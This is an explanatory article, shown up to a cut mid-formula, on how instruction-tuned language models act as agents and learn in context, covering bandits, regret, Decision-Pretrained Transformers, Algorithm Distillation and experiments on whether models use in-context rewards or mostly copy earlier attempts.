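# Instruction-tuned language models as decision-making agents: what they learn in context and how it fails

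## Language models as decision-making agents

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a computer command. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, the text it receives as input, and the model then outputs the next action. Companies use such agents to write code, analyse data and serve customers. The model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, stay fixed while the agent works, so anything it learns about a particular codebase, market or game during that time has to come from its context. Researchers study how well general-purpose models learn in this way and what goes wrong when they fail.

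### From predicting text to following instructions

Every language model starts as a predictor of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to each token given the ones before it. For a sequence of tokens $u_1, u_2, \dots$ the training maximises

$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta),$$

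where $\Theta$ stands for the weights and $k$ for the number of earlier tokens the model can use. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. To write, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, software draws one token and appends it, and the process repeats.

This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. In *From Tokens to Agents*, Barolo (2026) gives the same instruction to two versions of one small model. The base version continues the instruction as text, while the instruction-tuned version answers it.

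Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. The best-known early procedure comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give each output a single score predicting how much a person would prefer it. The language model then generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors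 preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Newer recipes keep this general order on a larger scale. Barolo notes that developers now often use millions of examples, many of them synthetic, where InstructGPT used 13,000 demonstrations. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published one recipe in full detail in *Olmo 3*. They trained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then applied three kinds of post-training, which means any training after the text-prediction stage. The first was imitation of good answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct. For the 32-billion-parameter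 reasoning model, text prediction took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The Instruct models in the same family also trained on function calling, which lets an agent act by writing structured requests for other programs to run.

InstructGPT's contractors compared answers to one prompt at a time. This procedure did not reward a model for trying an uncertain option now to choose better later. Ettinger and colleagues included multi-turn conversations in their preference data, but to make the model better at interacting with users, not at experimenting.

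### The agent loop

A language model keeps no memory between calls. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write it as a function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, that takes a prompt and returns an answer. A second call can take account of the first only if its prompt includes the first exchange.

In an agent, the software around the model is called the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, how results come back and when the work may stop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the term "harness engineering" to February 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces the whole task to context management, which aims to give the model everything useful at each step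 "and nothing irrelevant or misleading". No harness can fully meet that standard, because doing so would require predicting which parts of a history will matter.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) uses a small example to document one such harness, which runs OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current folder and, last, the user's request. Each item in the input has a role, such as developer or user, that indicates how much weight its content should have.

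The model first outputs some reasoning about the task and a tool call, here a command to print the contents of README.md. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the printed file to the prompt, and sends it all back to the model, which can now produce an edit that fits the file. More calls and results may follow, sometimes hundreds. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call, such as "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." If the user replies that something is missing, the harness appends the reply and the loop starts again with the entire history in the prompt.

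In Bolin's account of Codex, the old prompt is always an exact prefix of the new one. Codex sends the full history with every request, and the servers can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of the prompt has not changed, so the harness generally appends a note about a change of settings rather than editing the earlier text. This matters for learning because an early mistake also stays in the context, and every later action is conditioned on it.

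The conversation history cannot grow indefinitely, because each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together. When the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, a step called compaction. The agent then continues from this list, and any detail missing from it is no longer in the model's input.

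A language model can adapt to its context without any change to its weights. If a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, a large model will usually supply the French for it. This is called in-context learning. In an agent's context, the examples are records of what the agent did and what happened next. When a model uses recorded actions and rewards to improve over repeated attempts, this is called in-context reinforcement learning.

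### Decision processes, bandits and regret

To measure such improvement, researchers need problems in which the right choice is known to them and not to the agent. Reinforcement learning supplies two standard ones. The more general is the Markov decision process. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, define the version with a fixed length as a tuple

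$$\tau = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, H, \rho \rangle.$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. Given the current state and action, $T$ gives the probability of each next state and $R$ gives the distribution of the reward. An episode starts in a state drawn from $\rho$ and lasts $H$ steps. A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, possibly at random, and the best policy maximizes the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_h r_h$. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

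The coding agent fits this scheme loosely. The state is the condition of the files and programs on the computer, the actions are tool calls, and the reward might be 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The model acts as the policy. But it receives only the printed output of its commands, not the full state, and much everyday work has no numerical reward.

A bandit problem is the special case with a single state and a single step, played repeatedly. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The agent faces several options, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. In each round it picks one option and sees only that option's reward. This creates a conflict between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (choosing the one that looks best so far).

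The usual measure of success is regret. Write $\mu_a$ for the average reward of option $a$, $a^*$ for the best option and $\hat{a}_k$ for the option chosen in round $k$. After $K$ rounds the cumulative regret is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{\hat{a}_k}\right).$$

The formula uses average payouts, not actual ones, so a lucky win on a poor option does not lower the result. An experimenter who has set the averages can compute it, but the agent cannot because it does not know them.

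An agent that settles on an option too early can do worse than one that never learns. For example, an agent might choose repeatedly among five options that each give either 1 point or nothing. The best option gives 0.6 points on average and the other four give 0.4, so an agent loses 0.2 expected points each time it picks a wrong option. An agent that stays with a wrong option for 100 rounds loses 20 expected points, while one that picks at random loses only 16, because about a fifth of its picks are the best option.

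Exploring by trying each option ten times also loses 8 points, because 40 of those rounds go to inferior options. Even then, the best option alone has the highest score in just under half of all runs, because ten payouts give a noisy estimate of an option's average.

### Greedy choice, UCB and Thompson sampling

Greedy choice takes the option with the highest average reward so far, and it can permanently abandon the best option after a single unrewarded try. Suppose the agent in the example tries every option once. With probability $0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4)$, or about 35 per cent, the best option gives no reward while at least one of the others does. The best option then has an average of zero. The average of an option that has given a reward can fall but never reaches zero, so the agent never returns to the best option and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

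UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty. A common form scores each option by

$$\hat{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the option's average so far, $n_a$ the number of times the agent has tried it and $t$ the number of rounds played, and then takes the option with the highest score. After 100 rounds, an option with an average of 0.6 over 60 trials scores about 0.99. One with an average of 0.4 over just 4 trials scores about 1.92, and UCB tries it again. The bonus shrinks as trials accumulate, so the rule gradually stops revisiting options that really are poor.

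Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses randomness to explore. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the average reward of each option and updates it after every result. In each round it draws one value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. With a uniform starting belief, an option that has failed on its only trial still has a 16 per cent chance of drawing a value above 0.6, so a single failure does not rule it out. The method extends to Markov decision processes, where it is called posterior sampling. The agent draws a complete guess about how the world works and follows the best policy for that guess. Lee and colleagues point out that the required distributions often take too much computation to be practical.

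An agent stuck on a wrong option accumulates regret in proportion to the number of rounds. For Thompson sampling, the same paper cites an upper bound on regret that grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of options and the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Learning, exploring and planning

A model can score poorly in a decision problem because it learns badly from results, explores badly, or plans badly, and experiments have to separate these causes. If a researcher gives a model a finished record of 100 bandit rounds and asks for the best option, the answer depends only on how well the model learns from results, because someone else chose the trials. When the model makes the choices itself, its score also depends on exploration, since a model that could interpret any record perfectly might still gather a useless one. Planning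 matters in a decision process where an action earns nothing now but leads to a state from which the agent can reach a reward, as when it has to fetch a key before it can open a door. A bandit does not test planning, because no choice changes the next situation.

Lee and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, specifically to predict the best action from a record of past interactions. It matched UCB and Thompson sampling on bandits. They ended their discussion by saying that further work was needed to understand what this implied for "instruction-finetuned models, that are increasingly being deployed in decision-making settings". Their only example was Voyager, an agent from earlier in 2023 that used a language model to play the video game Minecraft.

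Their results do not settle whether instruction-tuned models have the same ability, because the training differs so much. They trained their transformer on many decision problems, each labelled with the optimal action. Instruction-tuned models are trained on web pages, demonstrations and human preferences. Human writing contains a lot of trial and error, so training on it might produce some of the same ability, but training on preferred answers might favour the choice that looks best right now.

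## Transformers trained to make decisions in context

Lee and colleagues call their model a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Its input is a record of actions and rewards rather than text, and its output is a probability for each possible action. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model trained this way makes the same choices as posterior sampling, with the same limits on regret. The proof applies to instruction-tuned models only if they meet those assumptions.

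### How DPT learns

Training requires many decision problems whose solutions the researchers already know. They build each training example in four steps:

1. Draw a task $\tau$, for instance a bandit with its own average rewards.
2. Draw a record $D$ of interactions with that task, which may consist of random choices.
3. Draw a query state $s$, the situation in which the model has to act.
4. Label the query state with $a^*$, the best action for that state in that task.

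The transformer receives the query state and the record, but not the task's hidden averages, and learns to predict the label. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j} -\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D_j),$$

where $D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions in the record and $M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D_j)$ is the probability that the model gives to the best action. The sum makes the model practise on short records as well as long ones. Since the label comes from the task and not from the record, even a record full of poor choices comes with the right answer.

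The record starts empty in a new task. Software samples an action from the model's output probabilities, then adds the action and its reward to the record. In tasks with several steps, the software updates the record after each episode. The model can also work from a finished record that someone else collected, and the software then takes the most probable action.

Each bandit in the main experiment had five options, with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The actions in the training records followed frequencies fixed in advance, so no record showed an agent exploring. DPT still matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 rounds on new bandits. It also did better than greedy choice on finished records.

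DPT could also outperform the algorithm that produced its training records. In one test, two hidden numbers determined the average rewards of all ten options, so a reward from one option gave information about the others. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on records from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. DPT had much lower regret than that version and nearly matched an algorithm that was given the structure in advance.

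Dark Room is a navigation test in which an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid for 100 steps, observes only its own position, and earns a point for every step spent on a hidden goal square. The researchers trained DPT on 80 goal squares and tested it on the other 20. Given records of random movement with an average return of 1.1, DPT averaged 61.5. If the record included a visit to the goal, the model went straight there. This result measures learning and planning but not exploration, because the records came from random movement rather than DPT's own search. When DPT had to explore on its own, it still solved the tasks faster than the main alternative, Algorithm Distillation.

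### Algorithm Distillation

DPT learns from correct answers, while Algorithm Distillation learns from another algorithm's attempts. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last competent ones. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it, by minimising

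$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ counts the tasks, $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far and $o_t$ is the current observation. The target $a_t$ is whatever the source algorithm did at that point, good or bad. Since the source improves over time, the transformer can predict its later actions well only by reproducing the improvement.

The method worked on tasks that the transformer had not seen. In one grid world, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gave 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and came close to the best possible score on tasks that were mostly new. A transformer trained only on expert records failed to explore or learn in most settings, because those records contained no learning to imitate. The context also had to span two to four episodes for the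 transformer to learn a near-optimal procedure, because a shorter context shows no improvement from one episode to the next.

Lee and colleagues found that Algorithm Distillation did worse than DPT when given random records in Dark Room. The target explains this too, because Algorithm Distillation predicts a policy somewhat better than the one in its context, which may not be the best policy.

### Why predicting the best action produces exploration

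DPT's loss is lowest when the model's output for each action equals the true probability, given the record, that the action is best. Suppose the training tasks are two equally common bandits. In the first, option A gives a reward 75 per cent of the time and option B 25 per cent. In the second, these rates are reversed. With an empty record, the ideal output is 50 per cent for each option. After one unrewarded try of A, Bayes' rule gives a 25 per cent probability that this is the first bandit, and so that A is the best option. A model that samples its next action from this ideal output tries A again a quarter of the time. Thompson sampling behaves identically here, because it draws a bandit from the same probabilities and takes that bandit's best option.

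Lee and colleagues proved this equivalence in general. If DPT and posterior sampling receive the same record and then face the same unknown task for an episode of $H$ steps, each possible sequence of states and actions has the same probability under both.

For bandits, the theorem covers DPT as described. For longer episodes, it covers a variant that also receives the states and actions of the current episode, so it can act on a single guess about the task throughout. The DPT in the experiments approximates this variant.

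The equivalence lets DPT inherit known limits on regret. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $K$ episodes and average rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\big(C\,H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}\big),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The result rests on three assumptions. The first is exact fit: for every query and record, the model's output equals the true probability under the training distribution. The second is coverage: no task is more than $C$ times as likely in testing as it was in training. The third is compliance, which means that whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions knew only the current state and the record up to that point, and nothing else about the task.

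Compliance matters because a chosen action can itself reveal something about the task. For a bandit record, the probability of a task is

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto p(\tau)\prod_j q(a_j \mid D_{j-1},\tau)\,R_\tau(r_j \mid a_j),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the task's frequency in training, $q$ is the rule that chose the recorded actions and $R_\tau$ is the probability of each reward. Random choice, UCB and Thompson sampling do not know $\tau$, so $q$ has the same value for every task and cancels out. Only the rewards then count as evidence. An expert who knows the best option picks it more often, and each pick becomes a clue.

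Lee and colleagues trained a second DPT on records with extra picks of the best option, which violate compliance. On finished records, this model behaved like an algorithm that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each average, whereas UCB adds a bonus. Such an algorithm favours options that appear often in the record.

### Records that the model has not seen in training

Exact fit is a strong assumption, because a deployed DPT generates its own records, which can differ greatly from its training data. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replaced this assumption with a bound on the error. Their analysis separates the algorithm that produces the training records from the expert that supplies the labels, so it covers both DPT and Algorithm Distillation. They proved that the transformer learns to imitate the expert's average choice given the record. If the expert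 knows the best action, as in DPT, this average is Thompson sampling. In Algorithm Distillation, the same algorithm supplies both records and labels, so the transformer ends up about as good as that algorithm, however many records it trains on.

Laskin and colleagues trained transformers that learned faster than their source algorithms. In one experiment, they kept only every tenth episode of each learning history. Performance improves faster in the shortened history than it did in the original, and the transformer imitates this faster improvement.

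With high probability, the transformer's total reward over $T$ rounds differs from that of its target by at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the variety of functions the transformer can represent, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best available transformer, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails and $c$ is a constant. The term $\mathcal{R}$ compares the records that the target algorithm would create with those in the training data. If the actions in the training data were chosen uniformly from five options and the target algorithm has settled on one, each further round multiplies $\mathcal{R}$ by five, so 20 rounds multiply it by about 95 trillion.

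Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, identified this exponential growth as a gap in the existing guarantees. To address it, they let the partly trained transformer make choices and add the resulting records, with the correct labels, to the training data. In their experiments, about two thirds of the later training records came from the transformer itself. They also found that such transformers can explore too little. Over 50 rounds or fewer, however, exploring less was an advantage, and the transformer had much lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, which suit long runs better.

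DPT now works on problems much larger than small grids. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a 928-million-parameter version on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and heating buildings. They tested it on 46 other tasks from the same domains. With expert demonstrations in its context, it reached more than 75 per cent of the expert's score in four domains. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well starting with an empty context as it did with demonstrations.

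The model's action probabilities also narrowed as the context grew, as posterior sampling predicts. But this is weak evidence for posterior sampling, because the contexts contained expert demonstrations, and a model that only copied them would show the same narrowing. Polubarov and colleagues consider exploration without demonstrations still limited. Their model also cannot work in an entirely new domain, because each group of tasks needs its own input and output layers. Instruction-tuned models do not have this second problem, since they can accept any task that can be described in text.

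### Exact fit and coverage in instruction-tuned models

A language model that fitted its training text perfectly would still lack DPT's guarantee, because it is trained to predict the next word a person wrote, not the best action. If the analysis by Lin and colleagues applies to language models, such a model would imitate the average choice of people who write records like the one in its context.

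Asking the model to imitate a successful person does not fully solve this. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show why with a small card game in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If the players in the training data choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win and half of those who start with a heart win, so two thirds of all winners started with a heart. A model that predicts a winner's first move therefore picks the heart two thirds of the time, although if it started with a diamond, it would play two more and always win.

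Post-training moves the model further from the assumption of exact fit. Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers, so the model's output probabilities no longer estimate frequencies in a body of data. An action given a 90 per cent probability may not be the best one in 90 per cent of similar cases, and sampling from these probabilities may not produce exploration in proportion to how much the model still has to learn. Researchers can fine-tune a general model on bandit problems with known answers, but ordinary instruction tuning doesn't include this.

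Coverage is also doubtful. For a bandit with five options and 100 rounds, the regret bound is about $22C$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret cannot exceed 100 here, so the bound is uninformative once $C$ passes about 4.5. Nobody can calculate $C$ for web text and the jobs companies give agents. A private codebase with its own conventions may have no close equivalent in the training data.

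### Compliance and human text

Human text violates compliance because people act on knowledge they do not write down. A programmer may open the faulty file first because a colleague told her about the fault, but the log shows only which file she opened. An action in such text is therefore evidence that the action was sensible, and a good predictor uses this evidence. The same inference is unsound when the model chose the action itself, because it did so without the hidden knowledge.

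Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed this error two years before DPT. In one example, an expert knows which of five options is best, and picks it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The best option pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A model of the expert's behaviour then plays alone, picks option 3 and gets nothing. The probability that option 3 is best should fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the model treats its own pick as the expert's, the probability rises to 33 per cent. The expert is six times as likely to pick an option if it is best, and this outweighs the failure, which is only three times as likely if it is not.

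Ortega and colleagues published three runs of 20 rounds for a player that makes this error. In two runs the player settled on a wrong option, and in one of these it chose the same wrong option 19 times and received five rewards. The correct method drops the factor $q$ for the model's own actions and learns only from their results. In all three runs with this method, the player was mostly choosing the best option by the end. A DPT trained on compliant records avoids the error because the actions in those records contain no clues about the task.

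Something similar can happen in a conversation. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who name an author usually know the name, so once the guess is in the context, the model treats Maxwell as the author. By the same reasoning, an agent trained on human text might repeat an action merely because it is in the context, which would be a reasonable inference given the training data. This is a conclusion from the theory, not an experimental finding about instruction-tuned models. Experiments do show general models copying past trajectories, but copying can have other causes.

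The effect may be smaller in practice for two reasons. First, Ortega and colleagues note that hidden knowledge matters little when the observations are informative. For example, if an error message names the faulty line, the programmer's choice of file adds little information. Second, post-training may reduce the effect because it trains the model on its own outputs. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining of this kind removes the error in simple cases.

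They also tested the remedy on a small transformer that had learned to open a 15-switch padlock from the games of experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five varied, so the model could not have learned the whole code from them. It still predicted success after its own guesses, as if an expert had made them. Retraining it on its own games, with failures marked as failures, cut the measured error in these predictions from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

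Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to later work. How much of the error remains after instruction tuning probably depends on the kind of post-training. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks exposes a model to the results of its own mistakes, but training on ratings of single answers does not.

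## What a model learns from its past actions and rewards

An agent's history records its actions and the rewards that followed. A model may improve because it uses the rewards, or only because the history contains examples of plausible attempts. To tell these apart, researchers change or remove the rewards and keep the actions the same.

Suppose option A paid out 8 times in 10 tries and option B 3 times in 10. A Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform belief about each option's payout rate ends with these average estimates:

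$$\text{A: } \frac{8+1}{10+2} = 0.75, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{3+1}{10+2} \approx 0.33.$$

Thompson sampling with these beliefs picks A next with a probability of 98.5 per cent. If an experimenter flips every reward, A appears to have produced a reward twice and B seven times. The estimates become 0.25 for A and 0.67 for B, and the probability of picking A drops to 1.5 per cent. A model that copies actions as often as they appear in the history would pick each option half the time in both cases.

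In real tasks, a model may already know something about the options. Suppose its prior knowledge is equivalent to 100 tries of each option, with average rewards of 0.75 for A and 0.33 for B. The flipped rewards then move its estimates only to 0.70 and 0.36, so it still prefers A. Ignoring flipped rewards is therefore good evidence of copying only if the model could not have judged the options without those rewards.

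### Learning labels from right and wrong answers

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could learn to classify messages from feedback alone. In one task, the model receives a bank customer's message and must output one of 77 labels for what the customer wants, but the prompt does not list the labels. Software checks the answer and adds the message, the answer and a sentence such as "You can do better!" to the context. When the model makes a mistake, the feedback does not include the right label. This is a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the agent receives some information before each choice.

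When the software kept the full history, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, fell from 17 to 10 per cent over 10,000 messages. The software was then changed to discard all failures and include each past success with a probability of 10 per cent, drawing a new selection for every message. The changing selection makes the model's answers more varied, which helps it find labels it has not used yet. With this method, Llama reached 66 per cent, and Qwen2.5 7B, a similar model from Alibaba, rose from 6 to 72 per cent. With as many correct examples as the context could hold, both models scored about 85 per cent.

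Monea and colleagues also varied the feedback while keeping the random selection. The table gives Llama's final accuracy in per cent on the bank messages and on a second set of requests to a digital assistant.

| Content of the history | Bank messages (77 labels) | Assistant requests (150 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (start of the run) | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Successes only | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Successes and failures | 45.8 | 58.2 |
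| Successes and failures, 10 per cent of feedback wrong | 39.4 | 58.6 |
| Successes and failures, all feedback inverted | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| All answers, no feedback | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| Failures only | 21.4 | 20.8 |

Llama's accuracy was 18 points higher with true feedback than with inverted feedback on the bank messages, and 13 points higher on the assistant requests, so the model did use the feedback. But its accuracy also rose by about 14 points on both tasks when it received no feedback. Monea and colleagues call the gains without true feedback negligible, which these figures do not support.

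The model learned little from failures alone, partly because the task has 77 possible labels. If all are equally likely, "wrong" rules out only one, while "correct" identifies the label. This does not explain why adding failures to the successes lowered accuracy from 66 to 46 per cent, since extra true information would not make an ideal learner do worse. The model may have treated the wrong labels as examples to follow, even though the feedback marked them as wrong.

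The best results also depended heavily on the software, which used the rewards to decide what to keep. The model then learned from a list of correct examples, as in ordinary in-context learning. Monea and colleagues still count this as reinforcement learning because the model had to find the correct answers itself. That label is fair for the system as a whole, but these results do not show that the model can weigh good and bad outcomes against each other.

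The researchers' best evidence that rewards matter comes from a test with meaningless labels. They replaced each label with the word "label" and an arbitrary number, so that the model could not guess which label fitted a message. When only successes were kept in the context, Llama's accuracy on the bank messages rose from 2 to 45 per cent, but it did not improve without rewards.

### Scoring repeated attempts at one task

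In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), a model worked on the same problem many times, and its prompt contained all earlier attempts with their scores. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received alternating instructions to make a completely different attempt and to make one that would score higher.

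After 50 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4.1 had solved 90 per cent of 100 puzzles. Independent attempts solved 49 per cent. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model criticises its own work in words, solved 47 and 44 per cent.

GPT-4.1 itself produced the scores in this game by rating after each step whether 24 was still within reach, so the improvement involved no information from outside the model. A history also helps a model avoid repeating itself, which independent attempts cannot do. To check whether this explained all of the improvement, Song and colleagues set every score to zero in one test, and in another removed the scores and only asked for something different each time. Both changes worsened the results, so the scores contributed something beyond variety.

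The environment supplied the rewards in ScienceWorld, a text game where the player does school science experiments. The best attempts of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini averaged 88 points out of 100 with scored histories, 83 with Self-Refine, and 75 with independent attempts.

Song and colleagues also asked a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training ended. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording an attempt contained. Independent attempts and Reflexion soon stopped improving, but attempts made with a history of earlier attempts and their scores kept improving over 200 rounds. This result is hard to attribute to prior knowledge, because the model could not have memorised the abstracts and the score was its only evidence of which guesses were right.

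The advantage was less consistent for a model that reasons at length before answering. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B solved 47 per cent of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, when given scored histories and 43 per cent when using Self-Refine. With the mode on, Self-Refine did slightly better, at 83 per cent against 80 per cent.

*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used guessed rewards instead of true ones. Its software retrieves questions similar to the one at hand, has the model answer each of them eight times, and treats the most common answer as correct. The software then tells the model whether each answer agreed with the majority, and the model writes a comment on its reasoning. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 7.9 to 18.8 per cent on AIME problems from 2024. The final answer also came from a majority vote, which often raises accuracy by itself, so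 the rewards may not explain the whole gain. Accuracy fell again as the history grew longer, and in one case Qwen3-8B ended below its starting accuracy.

### Flipped, random and missing rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that such improvement is mostly imitation. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, in which the reward is the share of tests a program passes.

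In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. It did better when it saw its past attempts with their true rewards than when it made each attempt independently. It did almost as well when the rewards were flipped, so that the worst program had the best score. Random rewards and no rewards gave about the same results as true ones.

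A model that chooses its own actions builds up a different history under each condition, and this complicates the comparison. In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues therefore fixed the history at five attempts per problem and changed only the rewards. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of the two programming sets, which makes 360 pairs of a problem and a model:

- In 14 pairs (3.9 per cent), true rewards beat independent attempts and also beat both flipped and random rewards.
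- In 133 pairs (36.9 per cent), true rewards beat independent attempts, but flipped or random rewards did at least as well as true ones.
- In 213 pairs (59.2 per cent), true rewards brought no improvement over independent attempts.

The figure of 3.9 per cent exaggerates the case against rewards, because a tie counts as no effect. If a model solves a problem perfectly with both true and random rewards, the pair falls into the 36.9 per cent. Ties must have been common, because without them true rewards would have come first by luck in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 49, even if rewards made no difference. They came first in only 14. The experiment does show that false rewards seldom did harm.

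Kwon and colleagues then measured copying directly. They showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten of its earlier programs for a problem, sampled 500 new ones and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten. When the model saw no earlier programs, 16.3 per cent matched by coincidence. Showing the programs without rewards raised this to 34.3 per cent, and adding true rewards lowered it only to 30.5 per cent. Labelling every program a complete failure still left it at about 27 per cent. Telling the model to try a different direction had almost no effect.

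The rewards did influence which programs the model copied. The best of the ten accounted for 1.8 per cent of new programs without rewards, 3.0 per cent with its true reward and 1.6 per cent with a flipped reward that marked it as the worst. For the worst program, the figures were 3.1, 2.5 and 3.0 per cent. All these changes go in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. By a measure based on the model's probabilities, the largest was about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the program at all. But the model still copied the best program nearly twice as often with its true reward as with the flipped one.

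A program's position in the history mattered more. When the researchers moved the best program to the end, the model copied it 13.2 per cent of the time. When they put the worst program there instead, the model copied it 3.2 per cent of the time, so it was not simply repeating the last thing in its context. The model might have used the reward or recognised the better program from its code. This comparison cannot separate the two explanations because both programs kept their true rewards.

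Damaging the earlier programs hardly mattered either. On one programming set, the model's new programs earned an average reward of 0.245 with intact programs in the history, 0.243 when the researchers had shuffled the lines of those programs, and 0.242 when they had inserted an error that stopped the programs from running. The average fell to 0.122 when the history held programs written for a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model picks up the general form of a relevant attempt. The ScienceWorld results support this less, because histories from a different task worked about as well as the model's own.

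The heavy copying fits the compliance problem's prediction that a model trained on human text treats actions in its context as sensible, but a general tendency to repeat text would produce the same pattern. Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-range models, the most capable being GPT-5-mini, and leave open whether models with more than 100 billion parameters behave differently.

### How attention could use scores

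Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its context. It gives each earlier item a weight and adds up the items' contents in proportion to these weights. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, show that this operation can carry out something close to reinforcement learning. They represent each earlier attempt as a vector $y_i$ with a score $r_i$ and construct a simplified attention layer that computes

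$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i.$$

Here $h$ is the internal state that determines the model's next output, $N$ is the number of attempts and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Moving $h$ towards $y_i$ makes attempt $i$ more likely, and a higher score moves $h$ further. The formula resembles REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm that adjusts a model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. Subtracting the average score from each score and using the simplest possible output layer makes the two updates to $h$ identical. This proves that attention can work this way, but not that it does in trained language models.

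The formula also suggests why a model might copy its failures. If scores range from 0 to 1 and nothing subtracts the average, every attempt with a positive score pulls the next output towards itself. Low scores only weaken the pull. In the more realistic version with softmax attention, the weights are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}},$$

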